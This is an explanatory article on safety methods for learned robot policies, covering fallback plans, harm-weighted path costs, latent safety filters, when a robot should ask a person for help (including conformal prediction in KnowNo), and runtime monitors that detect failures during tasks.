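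In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road. If its vision failed, it had to land off the road. The drone slowed down near the road and crossed only once it had a fallback plan that ended on the far side. A second drone, which looked for a fallback only after its vision failed, crash-landed in the road. Similarly, the medicine robot should enter a lift doorway only if it could clear the door on one side or the other without its cameras. In the simulations, the fallback also started whenever the program could no longer find a valid pair of plans, which is a safer default than Agarwal's.

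Sinha and colleagues also simulated an aircraft taxiing down a runway. Its vision network was trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, and in heavy rain its errors steered the aircraft off the runway. The researchers used 100 runs to set the alarm and 900 to test it. With a permitted failure probability of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. Over 80% of the stops made by the fallback prevented a failure, and the rest were unnecessary. The guarantee holds only if the alarm sounds by the time of the first large error and the other sensors stay accurate. The method also has no way to return to normal operation after a fault.

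### When the fallback breaks too

All these methods assume that the robot can still carry out its fallback. If the gripper suddenly opens or the power disappears, the outcome depends mostly on where the robot and its load were at that moment. Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, therefore treat some failures as inevitable and undetectable, and calculate what they would hit. At each moment of a planned movement, the cost is

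motion cost + w × (P₁S₁ + P₂S₂ + …)

The part in brackets is the risk formula from the first section, except that each probability P is conditional on the failure having happened. It covers harm from the robot's body, the object it carries and the contents of that object. The weight w sets how much harm counts relative to efficiency. A robot that minimises this cost might carry a bottle of hot water on the side away from a person, or move a heavy pan around a laptop instead of over it.

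To estimate P for a dropped object, Nguyen and colleagues draw a box around the object and another around each thing below it. P is the area where the two boxes overlap, seen from above, divided by the area of the smaller box. P is 1 for a cup directly above a phone and 0 for a cup beside the phone.

The same team built FailBench, a simulator based on the MuJoCo physics engine. It can shut down or loosen a joint, add noise or drift to a sensor, or disable the gripper mid-movement. It then records what the robot and its load hit, and with how much force.

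The first test covered only dropped objects. A simulated arm had to place one object on top of another on a table that also held objects of severity 2 and severity 10. The researchers compared four paths and simulated each one 60 times, with a 25% chance of a drop at a random moment.

| Path | Motion cost | Predicted harm | Observed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 5.6 |
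| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 0.27 |

Path 4 was the safest but needed 53% more motion than path 2, the most efficient one. With w set to 1, as in the test, the formula ranks path 2 first, even though path 3 looks like the best compromise, with only 6% more motion than path 2 and 93% less observed harm. Path 3 ranks first when w is between about 1.2 and 4.7, and path 4 when w is higher. Someone therefore has to decide how much extra motion is worth accepting to avoid a broken object or an injury before using the formula to choose a path.

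The predictions were also unreliable. Predicted harm was slightly lower for path 1 than for path 3, but observed harm was about eight times as high for path 1. With only about 15 drops per path, a few unlucky landings could account for some of this. The footprints also don't include how far an object flies or rolls after the gripper lets go. The four paths came from an ordinary planner, so the test shows that the measure can compare plans, but not that a planner can use it to find better ones.

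### Hazards that are hard to describe

Engineers can write a formula for the distance to a person, but hardly for soup that is about to spill. Nakamura and colleagues therefore trained a filter on camera images. It uses a world model, a neural network that compresses each image into a list of numbers, called a latent, and predicts how the latent will change after an action. A second network learns from labelled images which latents show a failure. The filter then learns a safety value V for each latent:

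V(now) = min[ℓ(now), highest V(next) over all actions]

Here ℓ is negative if the failure has already happened. V is the value of ℓ at the worst moment on the best path still available, so a negative V means failure is inevitable. When the V predicted for the policy's action falls below a threshold, the filter replaces that action with the safest one available to it.

In the simulation with the coloured blocks, a red block fell in 36% of attempts without the filter and 20% with it, while safe successes rose from 64% to 80%. The researchers then had a real arm lift an open bag of Skittles with a policy that grasped it by the wrong end. Sweets fell out in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spilled only one sweet. The filter also didn't interfere with a better policy that already held the bag correctly.

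The filter can only prevent outcomes that the world model can predict, so it needs examples of spills, and the training data included 150 demonstrations in which the bag spilled. The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours but failed to stop spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. A hospital is unlikely to want to collect 150 spills for every new kind of container.

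*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) partly addresses this by letting people describe a constraint in words. The filters reduced collisions, but collision rates on two tasks were still between 46% and 72% when the filters had to find the obstacles in camera images. They also guard only against hazards that someone thinks to describe. Agarwal's filter has a similar limit, since it guards only against the one object that the vision-language model names at the start.

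### Wrong models and missing information

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes how world models can make false predictions in unfamiliar situations, so that safety filters built on them miss even known failures. One remedy is to make several predictions and treat a situation as unsafe if they differ, although they can also all be wrong in the same way.

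*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated car that crosses a slippery patch, where it travels 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. On the patch the predictions barely disagreed, and the earlier filters let the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with what the camera shows a moment later. When recent errors are larger, it considers a wider range of possible next states and uses the lowest safety value in that range. This made the car turn away in time. But the errors rise only once the car is on the patch, so the method works only if there is still room to turn then.

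Perception errors are harder to correct if the filter never receives the relevant information. Mootz and colleagues simulated a ball rolling through a maze with a block in a random place. The camera images showed the block, but the world model's latent representation did not retain it. They then made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. A filter that used this latent representation never distinguished between the two scenes, rejecting both pushes in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116.

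The same filter came with a statistical guarantee that it would accept only about 2% of unsafe actions. It met that guarantee across all hazards combined, but it accepted 15% of the unsafe actions involving the block. The overall rate was low because most hazards came from the walls, which never moved. A buyer should therefore ask for the rate for each kind of hazard, especially for people.

### Filters that stop the robot

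A safety filter can prevent collisions but also keep a robot from finishing its task. In Mootz and colleagues' maze, the unfiltered planner reached the goal in 72% of the episodes in which a path existed. With a filter that used the world model's latent, it reached the goal in only 39%. In the other 61%, the ball touched nothing but ran out of time before reaching the goal. Adding safety labels to the world model's training did not help, but using a separate network trained only on safety labels did, because that network retained the position of the block. With that filter, the planner again reached the goal in 72% of the episodes in which a path existed, and the share of all episodes that ended with the ball hitting a wall fell from 37% without a filter to 6%. These results come from a single simulated maze, but they suggest that the same missing information can make a filter both too cautious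 and too lax.

Stricter guarantees make the filter reject more safe actions. When Mootz and colleagues lowered the permitted rate of accepted hazards from 2% to 0.2%, the share of safe actions it rejected rose from 30% to 67% with the world model's latent, and from 16% to 28% with the separate network.

Even a filter with perfect information can leave a robot stuck. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) examines how barrier filters can create resting points and loops that the original controller did not have. For example, if a chair stands exactly between the medicine robot and the ward, the policy may keep steering straight ahead while the filter keeps cancelling the movement. The robot then stands still even though there is room on both sides.

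On a robot arm, the filter may also block contact that the task requires. The whole-arm filter in *VLPSA* (2026) had a third as many collisions as an earlier filter, but about the same share of attempts succeeded safely. Some attempts failed because the filter kept the arm away from the object it was meant to pick up. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) addresses this by using the policy's internal signals to identify the object the arm is about to grasp, then removing that object from the list of obstacles. If the policy has chosen the wrong object, though, the filter will let the arm touch it.

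Retraining the policy can help as well. In *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), an obstacle blocked the shortest path in each of two tabletop tasks. With the filter on, the arm never collided under any policy, but task success recovered only when the training demonstrations covered a wider range of situations. This is probably because the filter's corrections move the arm to positions that ordinary demonstrations don't include, where the policy has not learned how to continue.

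## Deciding to ask before acting

A safety filter can keep the medicine robot from hitting anyone, but it won't stop the robot from unlocking the wrong drawer, since that movement doesn't exceed any physical limit. If a nurse says "leave the insulin for bed 4" and two drawers hold insulin, the robot can guess or ask. A wrong guess may harm a patient, but every question takes a nurse away from other work.

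### When a question is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the robot fails if it acts alone, L the loss from a failure, c the cost of asking, and q the probability that the helper's answer is wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a wrong guess, acting costs pL on average and asking costs c + qL. The robot should therefore ask when

pL > c + qL

Dividing by L gives the threshold: the robot should ask when p is above c/L + q.

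Suppose a wrong delivery adds 100 minutes of work for the ward, a question takes 2 minutes, and the helper is never wrong. If the probability p of a wrong delivery is 0.03, acting alone adds an average of 3 minutes, so the robot should ask. If p is 0.01, the average is 1 minute, so the robot should act. The robot should ask when p is above 0.02.

A helper who is wrong 2% of the time raises the threshold to 0.04, so the robot with a p of 0.03 should now act without asking. For a dangerous drug, L might be 10,000 minutes. The time spent asking then adds only 0.0002 to the threshold, and nearly all the rest comes from the helper's error rate. The hospital would therefore gain much more from making answers more reliable, for example through a barcode check, than from making questions quicker. The error rate also depends on how the robot words its question and how busy the helper is.

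The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. With a threshold of 0.02, a robot that estimates p at 0.01 when the true value is 0.05 will act when it should ask, and the ward will lose an extra 3 minutes per delivery on average.

### Why a model's own confidence falls short

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, so an engineer might take p to be 1 minus the highest of these probabilities. This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that answers given 90% probability are right 90% of the time. Language models often aren't calibrated. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) warn that these models tend to produce plausible but false plans with high confidence.

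*Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) tested how well models can predict what a person is about to do from the first moments of a movement. Models that ranked the possible actions more accurately did not necessarily have more reliable uncertainty estimates.

Many VLAs output each movement as a series of tokens, each with its own probability distribution. *INSIGHT* (2025) uses these distributions to decide at every step whether the robot should ask for help instead of making its next movements. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many options and low when it favours one.

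*Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) warns that averaging entropy over a whole task can hide brief uncertainty. Suppose a robot's entropy is 0.1 for 95 steps and rises to 2 for the five steps in which its gripper closes on a glass vial. The average is just under 0.2. An attempt with mild uncertainty throughout could have the same average, but the robot is far more likely to drop the vial in the first case.

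High entropy can also be harmless. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy point out in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) that there are several good ways to grasp a cup. A policy that splits its probability among them may succeed with any of them. One remedy is to train a separate network to predict when the policy's actions are doubtful. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), such a predictor worked better than action entropy for deciding when to call an expert.

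### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does not try to repair the model's probabilities. It uses past cases to turn them into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Ren and colleagues built this into a planner called KnowNo, which works in four steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the scene and an instruction, and proposes four possible next steps, A to D. The program adds option E, "an option not listed here".
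2. The model answers this multiple-choice question, and the program records the probability of each letter. Letters are easier to compare than sentences, because the probability of a sentence depends heavily on its length.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability is high enough.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks an option, supplies the missing action if E is right, or halts the robot if the right option isn't in the set.

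A calibration step determines what "high enough" means. People collect N past scenarios and mark the right option in each. Each scenario then gets a score:

score = 1 − the model's probability for the right option

A high score means that the model assigned low confidence to the correct option. For N scenarios and a permitted error rate of ε, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 400 scenarios and a permitted error rate of 15%, 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, so the threshold is the 341st smallest score.

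If that score is 0.7, the program keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3. When the model gives the left insulin drawer 0.55 and the right one 0.35, both stay in the set and the robot asks. When it gives them 0.90 and 0.05, the robot opens the left drawer without asking.

The method works because, if the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 401. The right option stays in the set when the score ranks 341st or lower, which has a probability of 341/401, or just over 85%.

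This argument holds even for a poor model, which produces larger sets and so makes the robot ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM-2L with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, 87% of the plans were still right, but the help rate rose from 67% to 86%.

### What exactly the method guarantees

With the 341st score as the threshold, the set of options contains the right one in at least 85% of new cases, averaged over possible calibration sets. But a hospital has only one calibration set, and for about one such set in a hundred, the true rate would be below roughly 81%.

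Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate to a stricter error rate, so that the target holds for 99% of possible calibration sets. With 400 scenarios and a target of 85%, that means calibrating to an error rate of about 11% and using roughly the 357th score.

Tasks with several steps need another change, because what the robot does in one step affects what it sees in the next. KnowNo treats a whole task as one case and gives it the score of its worst step, so the guarantee covers all the steps together.

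The guarantee applies to the set of options. It extends to the success of the task only if the robot can carry out the chosen action and the helper answers correctly. The robot then fails only if the right option is missing from the set.

### How often KnowNo succeeded and asked

A simulated robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls in response to ambiguous instructions. Some instructions used an unusual name, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, some a vague number, such as "a few blocks", and some a vague position, such as "next to the green bowl". Ren and colleagues ran 200 trials for each method and type of ambiguity, with a target success rate of 85%. KnowNo came closest to the target overall.

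A simpler method, Simple Set, assumes the model's probabilities are accurate and adds options, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds the target. KnowNo needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set to reach the same success rate.

The researchers also tested real robots. One arm did 50 trials with each method, sorting toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, only some of which the planner knew. A mobile robot in an office kitchen followed instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when one of the two bowls was metal. To compare help rates fairly, the researchers tuned Simple Set to get as many plans right as KnowNo.

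| Task and method | Target | Plan right | Task completed | Tasks with a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Food sorting, Simple Set | – | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Food sorting, no help | – | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | – | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | – | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking made a large difference, but the robots had to ask very often. The researchers made many of the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so a robot in a hospital with clear written orders should need to ask less. In the kitchen, the robot also failed some tasks even though it had the right plan, and asking about the plan could not have prevented those failures.

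The average also does not show how many errors occurred when the robot acted without asking. In the kitchen, the robot acted alone in 33% of tasks, and 13% of all plans were wrong. If all the wrong plans were among the tasks it did alone, it was wrong in about 39% of those. When the robot asks and the right option is missing, the helper can halt it, but when it acts alone on the wrong option, nobody gets a warning. A buyer should therefore ask for the error rate among the tasks in which the robot did not ask.

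### Where the guarantee can fail

The rank argument requires new cases to come from the same source as the calibration cases. Suppose a hospital calibrates its robot on weekday requests, but temporary staff at night use other names for the drawers. If a fifth of all requests now use these names, and the set contains the right option for only 40% of those requests, the overall rate drops from 85% to 76% without the method alerting the hospital.

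The hospital can recalibrate once it notices the change. Labelling 400 cases took Ren and colleagues about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. Yuan and colleagues recalibrate after every update to the robot's policy, because the update changes which actions the policy proposes. Recalibrating after updates covers changes the engineers make, but someone still has to watch for changes on the wards.

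The guarantee can also hold on average while failing for the cases that matter most. If 10 of 1,000 deliveries contain a dangerous drug, an error rate of 15% allows 150 errors, and all 10 dangerous deliveries could be among them. The safety filter had the same weakness with the movable block in the simulated maze.

Calibrating separately for dangerous drugs, with a lower permitted error rate, would solve this, but it requires enough cases of that type. The rank k cannot be larger than the number of cases, so an error rate of 1% needs at least 99 cases, and 0.1% needs at least 999. With fewer, the program has to keep every option, so the robot asks every time. That may be the right policy anyway for a rare and dangerous drug, as the cost rule also suggests.

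Option E is meant for cases where the right action isn't on the list. It works only if the model gives E enough probability, which depends on the description the model receives. Ren and colleagues assume that this description covers the relevant objects. If people calibrate the planner with complete descriptions but the robot's camera later misses a third insulin drawer, the model may confidently choose one of the other two.

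Helpers also make mistakes, which the guarantee doesn't account for. If the robot asks in 67% of tasks and the helper picks the wrong option in 5% of those, the success rate can fall by more than 3 percentage points. Ren and colleagues leave human error to future work.

Later work has made the method less demanding for helpers. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trained the language model itself to produce smaller sets, and the robot needed less help than with the comparison methods. But smaller sets don't extend the guarantee to changed conditions or rare dangers, or correct a mistaken helper.

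### What the person wants and what the robot can do

A robot can fail because it misunderstood the request or because it can't carry it out. Let a be the probability of a misunderstanding and b the probability that the robot fails even though it understood. If these are independent, the total probability of failure is

p = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose the medicine robot is almost sure which drawer the nurse means, so a is 0.01, but the drawer often jams, so b is 0.30. Then p is about 0.31, and with the earlier figures the robot should ask under the simple rule. But a perfect answer to "which drawer?" only lowers p to 0.30, so asking saves less than a minute on average and takes two. If a nurse can open the drawer by hand in 10 minutes, handing over the job saves about 21 minutes on average. To ask for the right kind of help, the robot therefore has to distinguish doubt about what the nurse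 means from doubt about whether it can do the job.

The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes an earlier planner, SayCan, that ranks an action highly only if it fits the instruction and is likely to succeed in the current situation. KnowNo adds a statistical guarantee but assumes that the robot can do whatever the planner chooses.

Yuan and colleagues combine the two ideas. In their system, a policy proposes ten sequences of movements, and a world model predicts how each would end. A vision-language model describes each ending in words, for example "the robot inserts the block into the back right hole". It then judges which description fits the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. Conformal prediction turns the resulting probabilities into a set, and the robot responds in one of three ways:

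- **The set contains a single action:** the robot carries it out.
- **The set contains several options:** the robot asks the person which one they want.
- **The set contains only "none of the above":** the robot asks a person to correct its movements by remote control, and a small second network learns from the correction.

The vision-language model is often overconfident, particularly when all the proposed movements lead to the same result. For example, a user may ask for the block to go into the hole on the side of their dominant hand. If all ten sequences put it into the right-hand hole, the model tends to accept that result, although the user may be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the model first list what the user might mean, with a probability for each meaning, and then judge the actions under each one:

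P(action) = P(action | meaning 1) × P(meaning 1) + P(action | meaning 2) × P(meaning 2) + …

If the model puts the chance of a left-handed user at 10%, "none of the above" now gets about 10% instead of almost nothing.

The researchers calibrated the system on 80 pairs of scenes and instructions, half of them ambiguous, with a target of 85%. A real robot arm then had to put a cup into a "clean" or "dirty" bin. The table shows the results for 20 trials with ambiguous instructions. The uncalibrated system also used a vision-language model to choose among the policy's proposals.

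| System | Right action | Justified request for help | Unnecessary request | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 50% | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| Calibrated, with questions | 65% | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| The same, after learning from corrections | 80% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Calibration cut the share of wrong actions from 40% to 10%. Learning from corrections then raised the success rate by 15 points, but it also doubled the share of wrong actions to 20%, because the robot no longer asked for help in any of the trials. That increase is only two trials out of 20, so it may be chance.

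The system also took little of people's time. In the cup task, a person intervened in 6% of the steps, counting each question as one step. The figure was 10% when a person watched the robot and decided when to step in, and 16% when disagreement between several policies triggered a request for help.

The guarantee depends on the world model's predictions and the descriptions of them being correct. The system fell slightly short of its target in simulation and in a second real task, inserting a block into a hole. Yuan and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of predicting precise contact. The test instructions came from the same list as the calibration instructions, so the experiments did not test new wordings.

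### Learning on a budget of interventions

If a person often takes over for the robot, the robot can learn from what that person does and need less help later. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, developed a method for deciding when such a takeover is worth the person's time. The robot asks for one if either of two measures is too high:

- **Novelty** is high in situations unlike those in the training data. The program trains several policies on different samples of the demonstrations and measures how much their proposed movements differ.
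- **Risk** is high when the robot is unlikely to finish the task. A separate network estimates the chance of success from the current situation, giving less weight to success that is further away, and risk is 1 minus this estimate.

The robot needs both measures because a situation can be familiar and still difficult. Threading a ring over a peg looks much the same every time, but a small error can wedge the ring. The person keeps control until the policy's movements closely match theirs and the risk has fallen below its median for past situations. This stricter condition prevents control from passing back and forth.

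The operator chooses a target rate for requests, such as 1% of all steps, and the program sets the novelty and risk thresholds so that 1% of past situations would have exceeded each one. In a simulated ring-and-peg task, novelty triggered a request in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%. Together they accounted for nearly 2% of steps, so an operator who wants 1% in total has to set a lower target.

After training, the policy completed 73 of 100 attempts at this task without help. A policy trained by a person who decided when to step in completed 57, and one trained only on demonstrations completed 24. Without either the novelty or the risk measure, the policy completed 49. When the robot could still ask for help after training, it succeeded in all 20 attempts. A real surgical robot routing a cable around four pegs succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts alone and all 15 with help.

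With ThriftyDAgger, the robot asked for help less often during training, but each takeover lasted longer. The helper made about 44 movements per successful attempt, compared with 20 for SafeDAgger, an earlier method in which the robot asked about four times as often. Hoque and colleagues' measure of burden counts both the helper's movements and the time lost in switching. By that measure, ThriftyDAgger takes less of the helper's time only if each switch takes longer than about eight movements. That seems likely for a nurse who has to walk over to the robot, but less likely for a remote operator already watching the screen.

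Ten people also supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 for the next best method, and the participants found 33 pairs of cards instead of 21. The result suggests that fewer, better-timed requests can help both robots and people get more done, although the participants were not doing hospital work.

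But a budget does not limit harm. If 5% of situations are dangerous, a robot with a 1% budget will not ask for help in most of them, and if none are dangerous, it will interrupt people unnecessarily. The risk measure also covers only whether the robot will finish the task. A robot about to deliver the wrong drug without difficulty may have a low risk score if nobody has labelled such deliveries as failures. A hospital could instead derive the threshold from the cost rule and then find enough helpers to answer the resulting requests.

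### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A fixed error rate is not enough if a single error is irreparable. A robot with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal error on each trip has about a 63% chance of making at least one over 1,000 trips. It also can't learn to avoid such errors by trial and error, because the first one can't be undone.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied whether a learning program can avoid them by asking a mentor. At each step, the program sees a situation and either acts or asks, in which case the mentor shows what they would do. Let μₜ be the chance that step t passes without catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is then

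μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

for T steps. The program's regret is the mentor's product minus its own. The aim is for both the regret and the share of steps with a question to approach zero as T grows.

Their first theorem shows that, in the worst case, any program that asks questions at a rate approaching zero will almost certainly cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so that an answer about one section gives no information about the others. If the number of sections grows faster than the number of questions, the program never asks about most of them and has to guess. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over many steps these risks make a catastrophe nearly certain.

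The second theorem is positive. The program keeps track of which candidate policies agree with the mentor's answers so far and follows one of them. It asks when it has no answer from a similar situation in which the mentor took the action it now proposes, and occasionally at random. Its regret and its share of questions both approach zero if the following assumptions hold:

- **Similar situations have similar risks.** If the mentor's action for situation y is used in situation x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from that of the right action by at most K times the distance between x and y, for some constant K.
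- **The mentor's behaviour is learnable.** The mentor follows a fixed policy from a known class, and that class is simple enough for a program to learn when mistakes are harmless.
- **The program recognises unfamiliar situations.** It can measure how far a new situation is from those it has asked about.

The program doesn't need to know K, and the mentor doesn't have to be perfect. But the theorem compares the program only with the mentor, so the guarantee is worth little if the mentor is careless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if a high-stakes task has no mentor who is nearly always safe, it may be better not to automate it.

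A useful theorem also has to show that the program can get work done. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) studied a learner that leaves exploration to a mentor. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues prove that, under much the same assumptions, a program can earn nearly as much reward per step as its mentor while asking less and less often. This holds even if some actions are irreversible, the program never gets a fresh start, and it never sees exactly the same situation twice.

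These results are about the long run, which can be very long. In the 2025 paper's bound for avoiding catastrophe, the share of steps with a question shrinks in proportion to

T^(−1/(2n + 2))

where n is the number of values that describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors, the share after a million steps is about 3% if n is 1 but 53% if n is 10. With ten values, it would take 10²² steps to fall to 10%. A camera image has thousands of values. The bound describes the worst case, so a real robot may need far fewer questions, but the theorem does not show how many.

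The assumption about similar situations is also hard to check on a ward. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimetres wide, which usually carry a similar risk of cancer. But two drug vials can look almost identical on camera and differ only in one word on the label. A program that compares images would treat the second vial as familiar and not ask for help. Engineers would have to give the program input that clearly separates the two vials, such as the barcode.

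## Detecting failure during a task

Asking before acting helps only with doubts that arise before the robot moves. For example, an arm loading the medicine robot's drawers in the hospital pharmacy may pick up the right vial and then drop it, which no earlier question would have prevented. A runtime monitor is a program that watches a policy while it acts and raises an alarm when failure seems likely. Learned policies need one because they often continue after a failure as if it hadn't happened.

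### Why a policy carries on with an empty gripper

*SAFE* (2025), a study of one such monitor, shows two VLAs missing the object they should grasp and then making the placing movement anyway. Yu and Qiu saw similar behaviour in nearly all of one policy's failures on their cheap arm.

A policy outputs only movements, so it cannot report that the last one failed. Its training also rarely covers what to do after a failure. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia et al., 2025) points out that most robot datasets contain mainly successful demonstrations. In these recordings, the gripper nearly always holds the object once it has closed. A policy can copy them well by moving to the target every time the gripper closes, even if it is empty. This probably explains the empty grippers, although the examples do not prove it.

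A simple rule could catch some of these failures. If the gripper's fingers close completely, it is holding nothing. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to check robot behaviour, says such rules need few resources and can be very reliable if they represent the task correctly. But the finger rule would accept a gripper that holds the wrong vial.

*Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 193 failed attempts by Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a VLA, in simulated kitchens. It estimates that the robot chose the wrong target in 24% of failures and lost track of the task's order or progress in another 19%. For example, when asked to put two pieces of broccoli in a pot and stir them, it began stirring while the second piece was still on the counter. Most of the remaining failures were physical, such as a pitcher that tipped over after the gripper let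 go. To catch all of these, a monitor has to detect both clumsy movements and smooth movements that don't achieve the goal.

### How to score a monitor

The detection rate is the share of failures that raise an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of successful attempts that do. The delay is the time between the start of a failure and the alarm.

Researchers often combine the two rates into balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful attempts that raise no alarm. A monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% has a balanced accuracy of 92.5%, and one that never raises an alarm has 50%. Another common measure, the AUROC, is the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success. It does not depend on the alarm threshold, and random guessing gives 50%.

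### Comparing successive plans

Sentinel, a monitor from 2024, measures how much a policy's successive plans differ where they overlap. For example, a policy might plan 16 movements, carry out the first 8 and then plan another 16, so that the two plans overlap by 8 movements. To measure the difference, Sentinel samples many possible plans at each step, 256 in the original work. The difference rises if the policy keeps changing course. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, calls this kind of failure erratic. Sentinel needs no examples of failures.

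However, a policy that moves an empty gripper smoothly to the target may still produce successive plans that agree with each other. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to check whether the task is progressing.

How well the comparison of plans works depends heavily on the policy. *SAFE* tested it on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. On held-out tasks, the method's AUROC was 85% with a VLA called π0-FAST but only 48% with its relative π0. The test sampled 10 plans per step instead of the original version's 256, so the original might have done better. But even 10 samples made π0 take 1.5 times as long to produce its movements, and π0-FAST 2.2 times as long.

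### Reading the policy's internal signals

A VLA calculates each movement through many layers of numbers. *SAFE* found that these internal numbers fall into a similar region when attempts at quite different tasks go wrong. In one example, they stayed outside this region while the robot made normal progress and entered it when the robot dropped a pot.

*SAFE* passes the numbers from the final layer to a small neural network, which outputs a failure score. The researchers trained this network on attempts at several tasks, labeling each whole attempt as a success or a failure. The alarm threshold at each moment is the average score of past successful attempts at that moment, plus a margin. Conformal prediction sets the margin so that only a chosen share of successful attempts ever raises an alarm. The guaranteed limit on false alarms may not hold for a new task.

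Two versions of the monitor had average AUROCs of 77% and 78% on held-out tasks in simulation, compared with 74% for the best alternative. With OpenVLA, a widely tested VLA, measures based on the probabilities of the policy's output did hardly better than guessing. Their AUROCs were between 50% and 54% on held-out tasks, which supports the earlier doubts about using a policy's own confidence. The monitor takes less than a millisecond per check.

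The researchers then tested a real arm on 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each. One version of *SAFE* had the highest AUROC there too. In two of the failures, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper.

*SAFE* has a weakness in its training, which treats every moment of a failed attempt as a failure. If an arm drops a vial at step 80 of 100, the 79 normal steps before the drop carry the wrong label. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, also use one label per attempt but let the network find the moment of failure itself. During training, they compare a failed attempt with a successful one and apply the penalty

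max(0, m − highest score in the failed attempt + highest score in the successful one)

If the margin m is 1 and the highest scores are 0.7 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.7. Only the highest scores affect this penalty, so the normal steps of a failed attempt can keep low scores. A second penalty treats the sharpest rise in the score as the start of the failure and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it.

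Park and colleagues compared the monitors on tasks that they had left out of training. This table shows the balanced accuracy of the plan comparison from Sentinel, the better version of *SAFE* in these tests, and Hide-and-Seek:

| Policy and setting | Sentinel's plan comparison | *SAFE* | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated tabletop | 62.4% | 77.5% | 83.4% |
| π0, simulated tabletop | 49.0% | 80.1% | 89.2% |
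| π0.5, second simulated benchmark | 59.1% | 64.1% | 71.3% |
| π0.5, real arm with cubes | – | 79.7% | 91.4% |
| π0.5, real arm with kitchen objects | – | 87.8% | 97.2% |

Hide-and-Seek did best in every row, except that *SAFE* was slightly better on the cube tasks included in training, with 99.2% against 96.6%. Its advantage is therefore mainly on new tasks. Park and colleagues also report that Hide-and-Seek's alarms came close to the start of the failure. They used a language model to mark that point in the videos.

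These monitors output a single score, so an alarm doesn't show what went wrong. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) tried to make the internal signals readable. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's numbers as a longer list in which only a few entries are active at a time. They then matched entries to facts such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper closing next", and kept only the matches that also held in attempts they had not used to find them.

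For each named entry, the monitor records whether the entry is active now, how often it has been active over three recent periods, and how often it has switched on or off. The failure score is a weighted sum of these values, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score stays above a threshold for several frames in a row. In one failed attempt, the entry for closing the gripper became active while the entry for being near the bowl was still inactive, so the explanation was that the policy closed the gripper too early.

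With π0.5 in simulation, this monitor caught 99% of failures with a false alarm rate of 3%. A comparison monitor that used all of the layer's numbers caught 95% with a false alarm rate of 6%. The first monitor detected failures a median of 10 steps after they began, compared with 25 for the other. But the researchers had moved and turned objects to make about 30% of attempts fail. They also tested the same tasks from new starting positions, so the result does not cover new tasks. In two tasks with another VLA, the AUROC was only 58% and 72%, partly because many failures happened after the period that the monitor scored.

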